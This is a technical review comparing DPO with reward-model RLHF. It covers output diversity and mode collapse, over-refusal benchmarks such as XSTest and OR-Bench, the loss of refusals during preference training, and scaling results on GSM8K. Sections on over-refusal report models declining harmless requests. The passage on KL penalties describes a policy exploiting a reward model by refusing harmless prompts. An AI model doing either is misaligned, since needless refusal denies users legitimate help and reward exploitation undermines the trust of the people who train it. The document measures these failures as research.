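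$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The table shows both measures for 16 invented answers, assuming that two answers are either identical in meaning or completely unrelated.

| The 16 answers | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All give the same idea | 0 | 1 |
| 15 give one idea, 1 gives another | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 8 give one idea, 8 give another | 0.53 | 2 |
| All give different ideas | 1 | 16 |

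The two scores usually agree because they come from the same embeddings, so a fall in both is not much stronger evidence than a fall in one. Neither measures quality, so a model that writes random nonsense can score very well.

### Direct evidence on fluency is thin

Researchers can measure fluency by counting grammatical errors or by asking people how well a text reads. Few of the studies described so far did either, and Janiak and colleagues did not publish their grammar ratings for PPO. The badly written Hausa refusals and the meaningless CodeContests programs show that DPO can damage fluency, but neither study tested whether reward-model RLHF would have damaged the same model less.

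Win rates are a poor substitute, because a DPO model can win many comparisons with longer answers, without writing better sentences.

### Why both methods narrow the output

Both methods have the same ideal policy, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. For two answers to the same prompt, this gives

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{\,(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

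Suppose the reference model gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, and the answers have rewards of 1 and 0, respectively.

| Beta | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 |

With beta at 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the second answer almost vanishes. This is fine if the answer was wrong, but a good answer that people like slightly less also becomes much rarer. If 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B, Bradley-Terry gives A a reward only 0.2 points higher than B's. Starting from an even split, the ideal policy gives A 55% of the time with beta at 1, which matches people's preferences, but 88% of the time with beta at 0.1.

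*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues from this formula that a policy that reaches its objective exactly will have little variety if beta is small, so the lost variety is not a fault in the training algorithm. The paper analyses reinforcement learning, but the argument also applies to DPO's ideal solution.

They point out a second problem, which changing beta cannot fix. If both answers in the example are correct and earn a reward of 1, the exponential term equals 1 and the split stays at 60 to 40. A correct answer that the reference model gives 60 times less often than another will still be 60 times rarer after training. They remedy this by raising the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. With beta at 0.1, an extra 0.04 points for the second answer would make the two equally likely.

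The narrowing also affects opinions. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, in multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. With both DPO and RLHF, the favoured side came to dominate the models' answers to new questions. More training or a weaker KL penalty also made the models worse at taking the other side when prompted to. The researchers ran DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1, so the results don't show which method narrows opinions more.

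In practice, DPO could produce less varied output than the ideal policy would. Annotators often label each pair only once, so a 55% preference can look like a certain one. DPO's implied reward has no upper limit, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* warns that a single wrong label can push it towards infinity. In real training, other pairs and early stopping limit this effect.

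### PPO compared with supervised fine-tuning

The best-known evidence that RLHF reduces variety comes from a 2023 paper in which Kirk, Mediratta and their co-authors compared PPO with SFT on summarising and following instructions. They measured variety among answers to the same prompt and among answers to different prompts. A model that opens every answer with the same phrase can lack the second kind.

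PPO did better than SFT on unfamiliar inputs, but its answers were less varied on both measures. This doesn't show that PPO's answers are less varied than DPO's, because DPO's could also be less varied than SFT's. The result may still have encouraged the idea that DPO preserves variety, since DPO avoids reinforcement learning.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of Olmo 3's answers after each stage of training. They tested 13 versions of the 7B model on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any reasoning before comparing them. The table shows changes in semantic diversity as a percentage of the base model's.

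| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | -62 | -4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | -38 | -23 | -5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning directly on the base model | | | -7 | 93% |

DPO seems to do little harm to variety in the Think line and a lot in the Instruct line, partly because the Think line had less variety left after SFT. DPO removed about 11% of that remaining variety in the Think line and 37% in the Instruct line.

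The difference probably starts with the SFT data. The Think model learned from reasoning written by only two other models. The Instruct line began with the Think model after SFT, then trained on answers from a wider range of sources. This second round of SFT restored some of the lost variety, so the Instruct line's 38-point loss is the net effect of both rounds.

DPO's effect on variety also differed by task. On GSM8K mathematics problems, it raised the Instruct model's average distance between answers from 0.105 to 0.141. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, it lowered the distance from 0.223 to 0.075. Someone who needs only one good summary would still benefit, because a GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred 95% of the model's summaries to the reference summaries after DPO, up from 20% before.

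Embedding distance can also miss the kind of variety that helps a user. In CRUXEval, a model predicts what a program will output. DPO cut the Instruct model's average embedding distance on this task from 0.218 to 0.068, yet the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 73.6% to 84.5%.

### Losing wrong answers or losing right ones

A model's variety falls if it stops giving many different wrong answers to a sum, but that isn't a problem. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between correct answers only. A fall on that measure means the model has become less varied in how it answers correctly.

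The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model on four tasks. The last column is the fall among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Instruct, all answers | Instruct, correct only | Share of fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
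| MBPP (code) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's own estimates of this share are mostly lower but put the tasks in the same order: 83% on IFEval, 57 to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. Most of the variety lost on IFEval, which tests instructions with precise constraints, was therefore among acceptable answers, while nearly all of the variety lost on HumanEval was among programs that didn't work.

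The HumanEval figure is the least reliable. The measure needs at least two correct answers to a problem, and in 16 attempts at each of the 164 problems, the base model solved only 14% of them at least once. The base model's score for correct programs therefore comes from at most 23 problems, probably easy ones with few sensible solutions.

Repeated sampling helps less when a model's answers vary less. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the final Think model's by only 0.4, because the Think model was already right about 93% of the time and its answers barely varied. On TruthfulQA, majority voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception being tested. A less varied model can repeat the same false answer more consistently without giving false answers more often on average.

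### Better stories, fewer ideas

Variety matters more in creative writing, where a user may want several different ideas. The table shows results on WritingPrompts, a set of story prompts. The win rate is against the base model, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge. The last row shows one of several models trained by reinforcement learning alone.

| Model | Variety in wording (EAD) | Average distance in meaning | Vendi score | Win rate |
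|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.540 | 6.9 | |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.72 | 0.276 | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.80 | 0.225 | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 0.79 | 0.202 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only, general reward | 0.36 | 0.523 | 6.7 | 53.6% |

The judge strongly preferred the trained models' stories, but 16 samples from these models contained the equivalent of fewer than three different stories, compared with almost seven for the base model. Most of the drop in variety happened during supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

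DPO made the stories more varied in wording, as measured by n-grams, but less varied in meaning, as measured by embeddings. Some of the disagreement about DPO and variety could come from studies that use only one of these measures. The base model's very low score for variety in wording may partly reflect repetition, which is common when base models write long texts at a low temperature.

### Why the stages don't settle the comparison

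In the Olmo 3 results, DPO reduced variety and reinforcement learning kept 93% of it, but there are several problems with using these results to compare the two methods.

The models trained by reinforcement learning alone had learned much less. They solved 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, close to the base model's 56% and well below the final Think model's 93%. Their stories were also about as good as the base model's. Because these models had barely changed from the base model, they would be expected to keep most of its variety.

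The stages also always came in the same order, with reinforcement learning after DPO in the two main lines. The small recovery in the Think line might not have happened if more variety had remained before reinforcement learning. In the Instruct line, the same kind of reinforcement learning reduced variety further.

Finally, the reinforcement learning was RLVR without a KL penalty, not reward-model RLHF. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty let the Think model return to answers that earlier stages had suppressed. But the pressure towards less varied answers remains without the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this pressure comes from maximising the average reward, and that the KL penalty only counteracts it. If two answers are equally good, a policy that always gives one of them gets the same average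 reward as one that alternates between them.

RLVR can also reduce variety when it runs for longer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7B Qwen2.5 mathematics model for 20 passes through the MATH training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

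They explain that if a model solves a problem one time in eight, it is already almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't improve the model's score over 256 attempts, but it can make the model repeat the solution it already produces most often. When the researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its score over 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

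### Variety among good answers

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* combines quality and variety in one score. Suppose one model writes 32 programs, of which 8 work and are all distinct. Another model writes 28 working programs, but only 16 of them are distinct. The second model produces more duplicates, but it also gives the user twice as many distinct working programs.

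The researchers turned 108 competition problems into open-ended tasks that specified only the input, and sampled 32 programs per task. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. They counted two valid programs as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the tests, even if their code differed. They also used 100 story prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the stories for quality and similarity.

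The table shows effect sizes, which are differences in means divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means the later training method scored higher, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Measure | Programs, SFT to DPO | Programs, DPO to RL | Stories, SFT to DPO | Stories, DPO to RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid programs or story quality | +0.51 | +0.10 | +1.52* | +0.51 |
| Variety that takes quality into account | +0.39 | -0.14 | +0.96* | +0.59* |
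| Variety in content, ignoring quality | -1.52* | -0.01 | -1.61* | -0.40* |
| Variety in wording | -0.63* | -0.78* | +1.12* | +0.28 |

The DPO models' stories were more alike than the SFT models', but so many more of them were good that the combined score rose. Both trends continued with the RL models. The DPO and RL models' programs varied almost equally in content, but the RL models' wording was less varied.

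The variety score for programs is an average over pairs of programs, and it oddly counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote the same working program 16 times and broken code 16 times would score about 0.52, while one that wrote the working program 32 times would score zero. This shouldn't much affect the comparison between DPO and RL, since both produced valid programs at similar rates.

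The "RL" models are a poor test of reward-model RLHF. The researchers labelled each model by its last training method and avoided pairing Meta's preference-trained models with Tülu models. The DPO and RL pairs therefore seem to come from Tülu 3, whose RL models were trained with DPO and then RLVR. The table mostly shows the effect of adding RLVR after DPO.

Story-quality ratings are the closest thing here to a measure of fluency. They improved with DPO and perhaps a little more with RL, although the p-value for the further gain was 0.055. A judge of creative writing also considers plot and originality, so a better rating doesn't necessarily mean more fluent sentences.

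### Training for variety directly

Ordinary DPO and reward-model RLHF reward good answers regardless of how often the model has already given them. Developers can modify either method to take repetition into account.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced DivPO, a version of DPO that selects preference pairs differently. From several answers to a prompt, it takes the most unusual of the good ones as the chosen answer and the least unusual of the poor ones as the rejected answer. Darling, a method by Li, Zhang and colleagues, instead changes the reward in GRPO by multiplying each answer's quality score by a measure of how many of the other sampled answers differ from it in meaning.

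The comparison used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 10,000 chat prompts and a learned reward model. The last column shows the number of answers with different meanings on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Different answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 4.34 |
| Darling | 55.2 | 5.49 |

The middle rows compare DivPO, which was designed to increase variety, with plain GRPO, which was not. The experiment didn't include plain DPO, so these rows don't establish that DPO is more varied and less accurate than reward-model RLHF. Reinforcement learning did better than DivPO on both measures once its reward included variety. After training with Darling, the 70B model's four suggestions for the wallet were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again.

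Another DPO-style method, described in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026), trains an AI agent to keep several successful strategies. Standard DPO contrasts successes with failures but does not specify how to divide probability among the successes. This method sets a target for that division by partly evening out the reference model's preferences. If the reference model split probability 80 to 20 between two successful actions, the default setting would aim for 67 to 33. In tests with a small Qwen3 model on two games and a simulated shop, the method succeeded more often than DPO and DivPO and found more of the successful strategies. The researchers did not compare it with reward-model RLHF.

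### Comparing DPO with reward-model RLHF

Only two of the experiments described so far measured variety after training the same starting model separately with DPO and with a learned reward model. Janiak and colleagues found almost no difference in diversity scores between the two methods. In the summarisation study by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, GRPO's summaries were clearly more varied than DPO's.

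The second result may be due more to how far each model moved than to the methods. The DPO model's much higher win rate on Reddit posts suggests it had learned the preferences more thoroughly. A GRPO model with a weaker KL penalty might have become both better and less varied.

None of these studies shows that DPO produces more varied output than reward-model RLHF. They offer slight evidence that its output is less varied, but each study ran each method only once, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

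## Testing for needless refusals

A model that has learned to decline harmful requests may also decline harmless ones that look similar, which researchers call over-refusal or false refusal. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2 Chat where to buy a can of coke, and it replied that it could not help anyone obtain illegal drugs. DPO and reward-model RLHF can each reduce or increase over-refusal, because both learn from preference pairs in which one answer may be a refusal.

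### Harmless prompts that look harmful

XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types. Some use a violent word in a harmless sense, some ask about violence in video games, and others ask for a fictional character's private details. Another 200 prompts are slightly edited versions of these that a model should refuse. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person".

Röttger and colleagues read every answer and marked it as a full answer, a full refusal or a partial refusal. In one partial refusal, the model warned that killing time at an airport is unsafe, then suggested ways to do it. The table shows their results on the safe prompts. A system prompt is standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

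| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 70B with its original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B without it | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct with a safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

These models are old, but the table shows that a system prompt can greatly change the refusal rate without further training. A fair test of DPO against PPO therefore needs the same system prompt and the same rule for counting partial refusals for both. Llama 2's rate in the first row is 38% if only full refusals count and 59.6% if partial ones count too. *DOG-DPO* (2026), a paper on selecting preference pairs for safety training, counts each partial refusal as half, which would give 48.8%.

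XSTest has become too easy for many newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B already answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts properly. To build a larger and harder test, they had one language model write harmful requests and then rewrite them as harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, plus 600 harmful ones for comparison. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models refused.

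Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% (about 1,400) of the 80,000 prompts that pass the vote are still harmful. The share could be higher in the hard subset, because it contains prompts that several models refused. Refusing the harmful ones would be correct.

### Why one refusal rate is not enough

Tests for over-refusal need both safe and harmful prompts, because a model can get a perfect over-refusal score by answering everything and can avoid helping with any harmful request by refusing everything. Mistral 7B Instruct rarely refused XSTest's safe prompts, but it also complied with very unsafe ones. Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, so the safer models generally also refused more harmless prompts.

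If training lowers the over-refusal rate, the model may have become better at recognising harmless requests, or it may just refuse less of everything. Researchers can tell which only by also measuring how often it answers harmful requests.

### DPO and PPO on the same 7B model

Janiak and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with DPO and with PPO on the same preference data, then measured both rates. They tested for false refusals on the four sets of ordinary prompts they had used for factuality, and for harmful answers on three sets of harmful prompts. The table shows the paper's main results at a temperature of 1.0, which leave out one ordinary set, the summaries of Reddit posts.

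| Measure | Test prompts | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | AlpacaFarm | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| | AlpacaEval | 1.4% | 2.2% | 5.2% |
| | Sequential Instructions | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Harmful prompts answered | PKU-SafeRLHF | 19.5% | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| | BeaverTails | 58.1% | 11.0% | 17.9% |
| | DataAdvisor | 91.3% | 2.4% | 2.0% |

Both methods greatly reduced harmful answers, and neither refused more than about 5% of the harmless prompts in any of these sets. DPO gave fewer harmful answers than PPO on two of the three sets of harmful prompts, without refusing more harmless prompts overall.

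Some of the published false-refusal figures look wrong. The paper gives SFT's rate on Sequential Instructions as 9.0%, but SFT's overall safety score is consistent only with 0.9%, the figure used in the table above. DPO's three rates are identical at both temperatures, which suggests someone copied one column into the other. The safety scores imply DPO rates of about 1.1%, 1.8% and 1.3% at this temperature, so correcting them would not change the overall conclusion.

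Refusal rates on ordinary prompts do little to distinguish the methods. On AlpacaFarm, DPO and PPO differ by about one refusal in 1,033 answers. Only AlpacaEval shows a clear gap, with PPO refusing about 42 times in 805 answers and DPO about 18. XSTest or OR-Bench might have shown a much larger gap, or the opposite ranking.

The choice of judge could matter too. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the study's Llama judge on false refusals only 49 to 55% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with the Llama judge at least 98.8% of the time but with GPT-4o-mini only about half the time, so GPT-4o-mini is probably the outlier.

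The base model mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. After Janiak and colleagues trained Qwen2 with DPO, it still answered 42% of the harmful prompts in both BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, compared with 11% and 2% for LLaMA-7B. Qwen2 refused at most 1.5% of the harmless prompts in any of the three ordinary sets. They did not train Qwen2 with PPO.

### Moving too far from the reference model

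PPO's low false-refusal rates depended on a strong KL penalty. Janiak and colleagues chose it because false refusals rose steeply once the KL divergence from the SFT model went above about 6. They give no rates for the other runs, but the increase could easily exceed the three-point gap between DPO and PPO on AlpacaEval. If so, the strength of the penalty affects over-refusal more than the choice between DPO and PPO does.

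The training data may explain the rise. Slightly more than half the preference pairs came from a safety dataset, in which each pair had one safe and one unsafe answer. A reward model trained on them could learn to give refusals high scores in general. A policy held close to the SFT model can't exploit this very much, but one with more freedom could raise its reward by refusing harmless requests too.

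DPO has no reward model to exploit in this way, but its policy can also drift from the reference model. Without knowing DPO's KL divergence from that model, we can't tell whether it would refuse less than PPO at the same divergence.

### Missing results on XSTest and OR-Bench

No published comparison seems to give separate over-refusal rates on XSTest or OR-Bench for DPO and reward-model RLHF. Ivison and colleagues came closest by running XSTest on their DPO and PPO models, but they combined the result with that of ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, into one safety score. PPO's average lead on that score came from a single dataset.

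Even a separate XSTest score from their study would not settle the question, because they used F1. This combines precision, the share of a model's refusals that were correct, with recall, the share of unsafe prompts that it refused:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Three invented models show the difficulty.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused, of 200 | Safe prompts refused, of 250 | F1 |
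|---|---|---|---|
| Overcautious | 200 | 50 | 88.9% |
| Too permissive | 160 | 0 | 88.9% |
| Refuses everything | 200 | 250 | 61.5% |

The first two models have opposite faults but the same F1 score, so a model trained with DPO and one trained with PPO could also have the same F1 score even if they differed greatly in over-refusal.

The paper gives separate XSTest scores for best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. With four reward models, F1 ranged from 84.6% to 86.3%, compared with 85.3% for the SFT model alone. The reward models therefore had little net effect on F1, although better refusal of harmful prompts could have offset an increase in needless refusals, or the reverse.

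The reward model that Ivison and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback seems to have learned little about safety. On pairs of answers from a safety test, it scored the right one higher 52.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. Neither PPO with this reward model nor DPO on the same data moved the overall safety score more than 0.1 points from its level after SFT. Neither method can learn much about when to refuse from preference pairs that contain little information about it.

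### Preference training can remove refusals

Training for general helpfulness can also weaken refusals that a model learned earlier. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied this with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model taken from early in its pretraining. They made two versions that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which were ordinary web text for one and harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers for the other. Both versions then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same further training.

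After SFT, the two versions refused a similar share of harmful prompts, 89.5% and 88.2%. The table shows how many percentage points each rate fell in later training, averaged over three random seeds and three sets of harmful prompts.

| Training after SFT | Web version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| GRPO on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
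| GRPO on arithmetic puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |

None of this training was about safety. The model lost fewer refusals with Chatbot Arena than with UltraFeedback, but that run had only about 160 updates, against 469, and the loss of refusals per update was similar. The difference therefore doesn't mean that Chatbot Arena votes favour refusals. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic also removed refusals, so the problem isn't specific to DPO. However, those runs used checked answers, so they don't show what reward-model RLHF would do with the same preference pairs.

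The safety version kept more of its refusals, but many of them were needless. Lu and colleagues used OR-Bench to measure how much each version's refusal rate fell during DPO. The safety version's rate fell 11.3 points less than the web version's on harmful prompts and 13.5 points less on hard harmless ones. A separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in harmfulness between the two versions' answers. Keeping more refusals therefore made the model more cautious without clearly making it safer.

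The loss may be smaller in well-trained models. When Lu and colleagues used the same recipe on a version trained on about 4 trillion tokens instead of 49 billion, it still refused about 85% of harmful prompts after DPO, whereas the early web version's rate had fallen to about 57%. The safety score of the 13B model that Ivison and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with DPO did not fall.

DPO can also remove refusals even when the training data is meant to add them. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues described earlier, this happened because most pairs contained two refusals.

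### Training examples that change over-refusal

Developers can also use preference pairs to reduce over-refusal. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies preference training to image-and-text models that refuse too often after SFT. The pairs train the models to answer when they can and to abstain when they lack the knowledge to answer.

Small changes to the SFT examples can matter just as much. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 general examples and 256 refusals. They rewrote the refusals in several ways but left the harmful requests unchanged.

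| Form of the refusals in training | XSTest safe prompts answered | AdvBench harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock apology, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Stock apology only | 48% | 3% |
| Reasons, then stock apology | 60% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% |
| Reasons only, naming the specific request | 80% | 4% |

Kim and Kim argue that a stock apology teaches the model to react to alarming words instead of the request's meaning. Rewriting 256 examples changed the share of safe prompts that the model answered, by up to 41 percentage points. On a second set of harmful prompts, the reasons-only version answered 6% and the version that apologised first answered 2%, so the gain may come with a small loss of safety.

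These experiments did not include DPO or RLHF. But if two preference-trained models started from different SFT data, that difference alone could explain a large gap in over-refusal between them.

### Refusing because the evidence is missing

A high refusal rate is sometimes appropriate. If a user shows a model a photo of a closed box and asks what is inside, the model should say that it can't tell. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested three image-and-text models on 900 questions that the images could not answer, so a higher refusal rate is generally better on this test.

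| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% |
| InternVL3 8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% |

DPO raised the refusal rate by 4.5 points in one model and by 54 in another, so the method alone doesn't determine how often a model refuses. The study did not include reward-model RLHF.

A model can also refuse without noticing that evidence is missing. Suresh and colleagues therefore separated refusals that cited missing evidence from those that cited safety and those that gave no clear reason. They also counted responses that combined a refusal with an attempt to answer. These made up as much as 24.1% of the Qwen model's responses after DPO, so its refusal rate of 88.7% overstates how well it had learned to abstain.

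To check for over-refusal, the researchers asked every model to describe each of 176 images, and none refused. But such requests are easy to recognise as answerable, much as ordinary chat prompts are easy to recognise as harmless. A harder test would use answerable questions that closely resemble unanswerable ones, just as XSTest uses safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

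## Checking whether results hold across model sizes

Most comparisons of DPO with reward-model RLHF used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, but many deployed models are far larger. Reward-model RLHF also involves two model sizes, the policy's and the reward model's, whereas DPO involves only the policy's.

### GSM8K at four sizes

Li carried out about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, all in one software framework, oxRL. The main comparison covers eight methods:

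- SFT, DPO and KTO.
- IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers.
- SimPO, which has no reference model and compares the answers' average log probability per token.
- SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO, three versions of GRPO.

All methods trained on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. SFT trained the model to imitate the dataset's reference solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of solutions the model had written. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test problems.

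| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | not run | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run | not run |
| GSPO | 19.9% | 39.6% | not run | not run |
| CISPO | 0.2% | 5.2% | not run | not run |

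Of the five methods tested at both 1.5B and 7B, SimPO rises from last to first and SFT falls from first to last. Li concludes that rankings at 3B or below don't predict rankings at 7B.

This reversal doesn't involve reinforcement learning, which Li ran only on the two smallest models because each run needs two GPUs. DPO was 1.5 points ahead of SGRPO at 0.5B and 8.9 points behind at 1.5B. The change may not be due to size, because the 0.5B test included no worked examples and the 1.5B test included eight. The 1.5B result also depends on the version of GRPO, since GSPO and CISPO both did worse than DPO.

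Li's reinforcement learning runs, which had no KL penalty, were almost certainly RLVR. If so, the study contains no reward-model RLHF at any size. Li doesn't state which reward the runs used, and the oxRL documentation lists both a function that checks GSM8K answers and one that calls a trained reward model. But Li never mentions training a reward model, and attributes SGRPO's success at 1.5B to the model finding enough correct solutions.

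### Other tasks at 1.5B

Five 1.5B models, each trained with a different method (SGRPO, SFT, KTO, DPO or SimPO), differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K. On MATH, they all scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, a spread of 0.54 points. Sampling error on 5,000 problems is about 0.6 points per score, so their order on MATH could be due to chance. On three tests of general reasoning, every trained model's average was within 0.3 points of the untrained model's.

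The 19.3-point spread also depends on which methods Li counted. It would be 8.9 points without SimPO and 52.8 with CISPO. SGRPO's lead on GSM8K may come mostly from following that test's answer format better, since the lead didn't carry over to harder mathematics.

### How much of the reversal is formatting

The scores above come from strict matching, which accepts an answer only in the expected format. Flexible matching takes the last number in the text as the answer. The 1.5B and 3B scores below come from Li's original runs, so some differ slightly from those above.

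| Model | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, SFT | 54.7% | 55.6% |
| 1.5B, DPO | 51.2% | 49.8% |
| 3B, no training | 10.7% | 62.9% |
| 3B, SFT | 18.0% | 44.3% |
| 3B, DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.9% | 40.6% |
| 7B, SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| 7B, DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| 7B, IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| 7B, KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

At 3B, SFT and DPO seem to help under strict matching, but under flexible matching all three trained models score about 20 points below the untrained one. The 3B scores are therefore a poor guide to mathematical ability.

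At 7B, DPO ranks first and SimPO fourth under flexible matching. Oddly, SimPO scored lower on this more lenient test. Perhaps the model often wrote more numbers after its marked answer, and the flexible scorer took the last one as the answer. Neither scorer is likely to accept many wrong answers, so a model's true accuracy is probably at least the higher of its two scores. The higher score is 85.8% for SimPO and 85.0% for DPO, a difference too small to show which is more accurate with 1,319 problems.

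With flexible matching, SFT was 5.8 points ahead of DPO at 1.5B but 4.7 points behind at 7B, so formatting doesn't explain the reversal. The training data could, because only SFT used the reference solutions. These may be better than what a 1.5B model writes but of little help to a 7B model that already solves three-quarters of the problems.

SimPO's settings may also have contributed to its erratic results. Its loss is

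$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\bar{\ell}_w-\bar{\ell}_l)-\gamma\big)$$

where $\bar{\ell}_w$ and $\bar{\ell}_l$ are the average log probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\gamma$ is a target margin. Li set beta to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.5. To reach the target, the averages would have to differ by 5, which means that a typical token in the chosen answer would be about 148 times as probable as one in the rejected answer. Ordinary solutions to the same problem rarely differ that much, so the loss keeps pushing on pairs that the model already orders correctly.

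### LoRA and the seed fault

The 7B runs used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. To check whether LoRA had caused the reversal, Li trained the 3B model with and without LoRA. SFT scored 18.4% with full training and 18.0% with LoRA, DPO scored 14.4% and 16.0%, and SimPO scored 6.9% both times. Li concludes that model size, not LoRA, caused the reversal.

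This is weak evidence, because formatting errors dominate the 3B scores. Two of the three LoRA scores, 18.04% for SFT and 6.90% for SimPO, also match the original full-training scores to two decimal places, which could be a copying error. Nobody ran full training at 7B to settle the question.

Runs were identical because of a fault in how the software ordered the training data. A new random seed should change that order, but the PyTorch component that shuffles the data has its own seed, which stays at 0 unless the programmer changes it. Li's framework left it at 0, so runs of the same method, which started from the same weights, also saw the same examples in the same order. DPO at 1.5B, for example, scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

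After fixing the fault, Li repeated the 1.5B runs with three seeds per method. The ranking held, but DPO scored 48.2% to 49.6%, down from 51.2%, and SimPO scored 36.9% to 41.1%, down from 43.4%. At 3B, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li didn't repeat the 7B runs, so each 7B score is effectively from a single run, even where the paper reports a standard deviation of zero.

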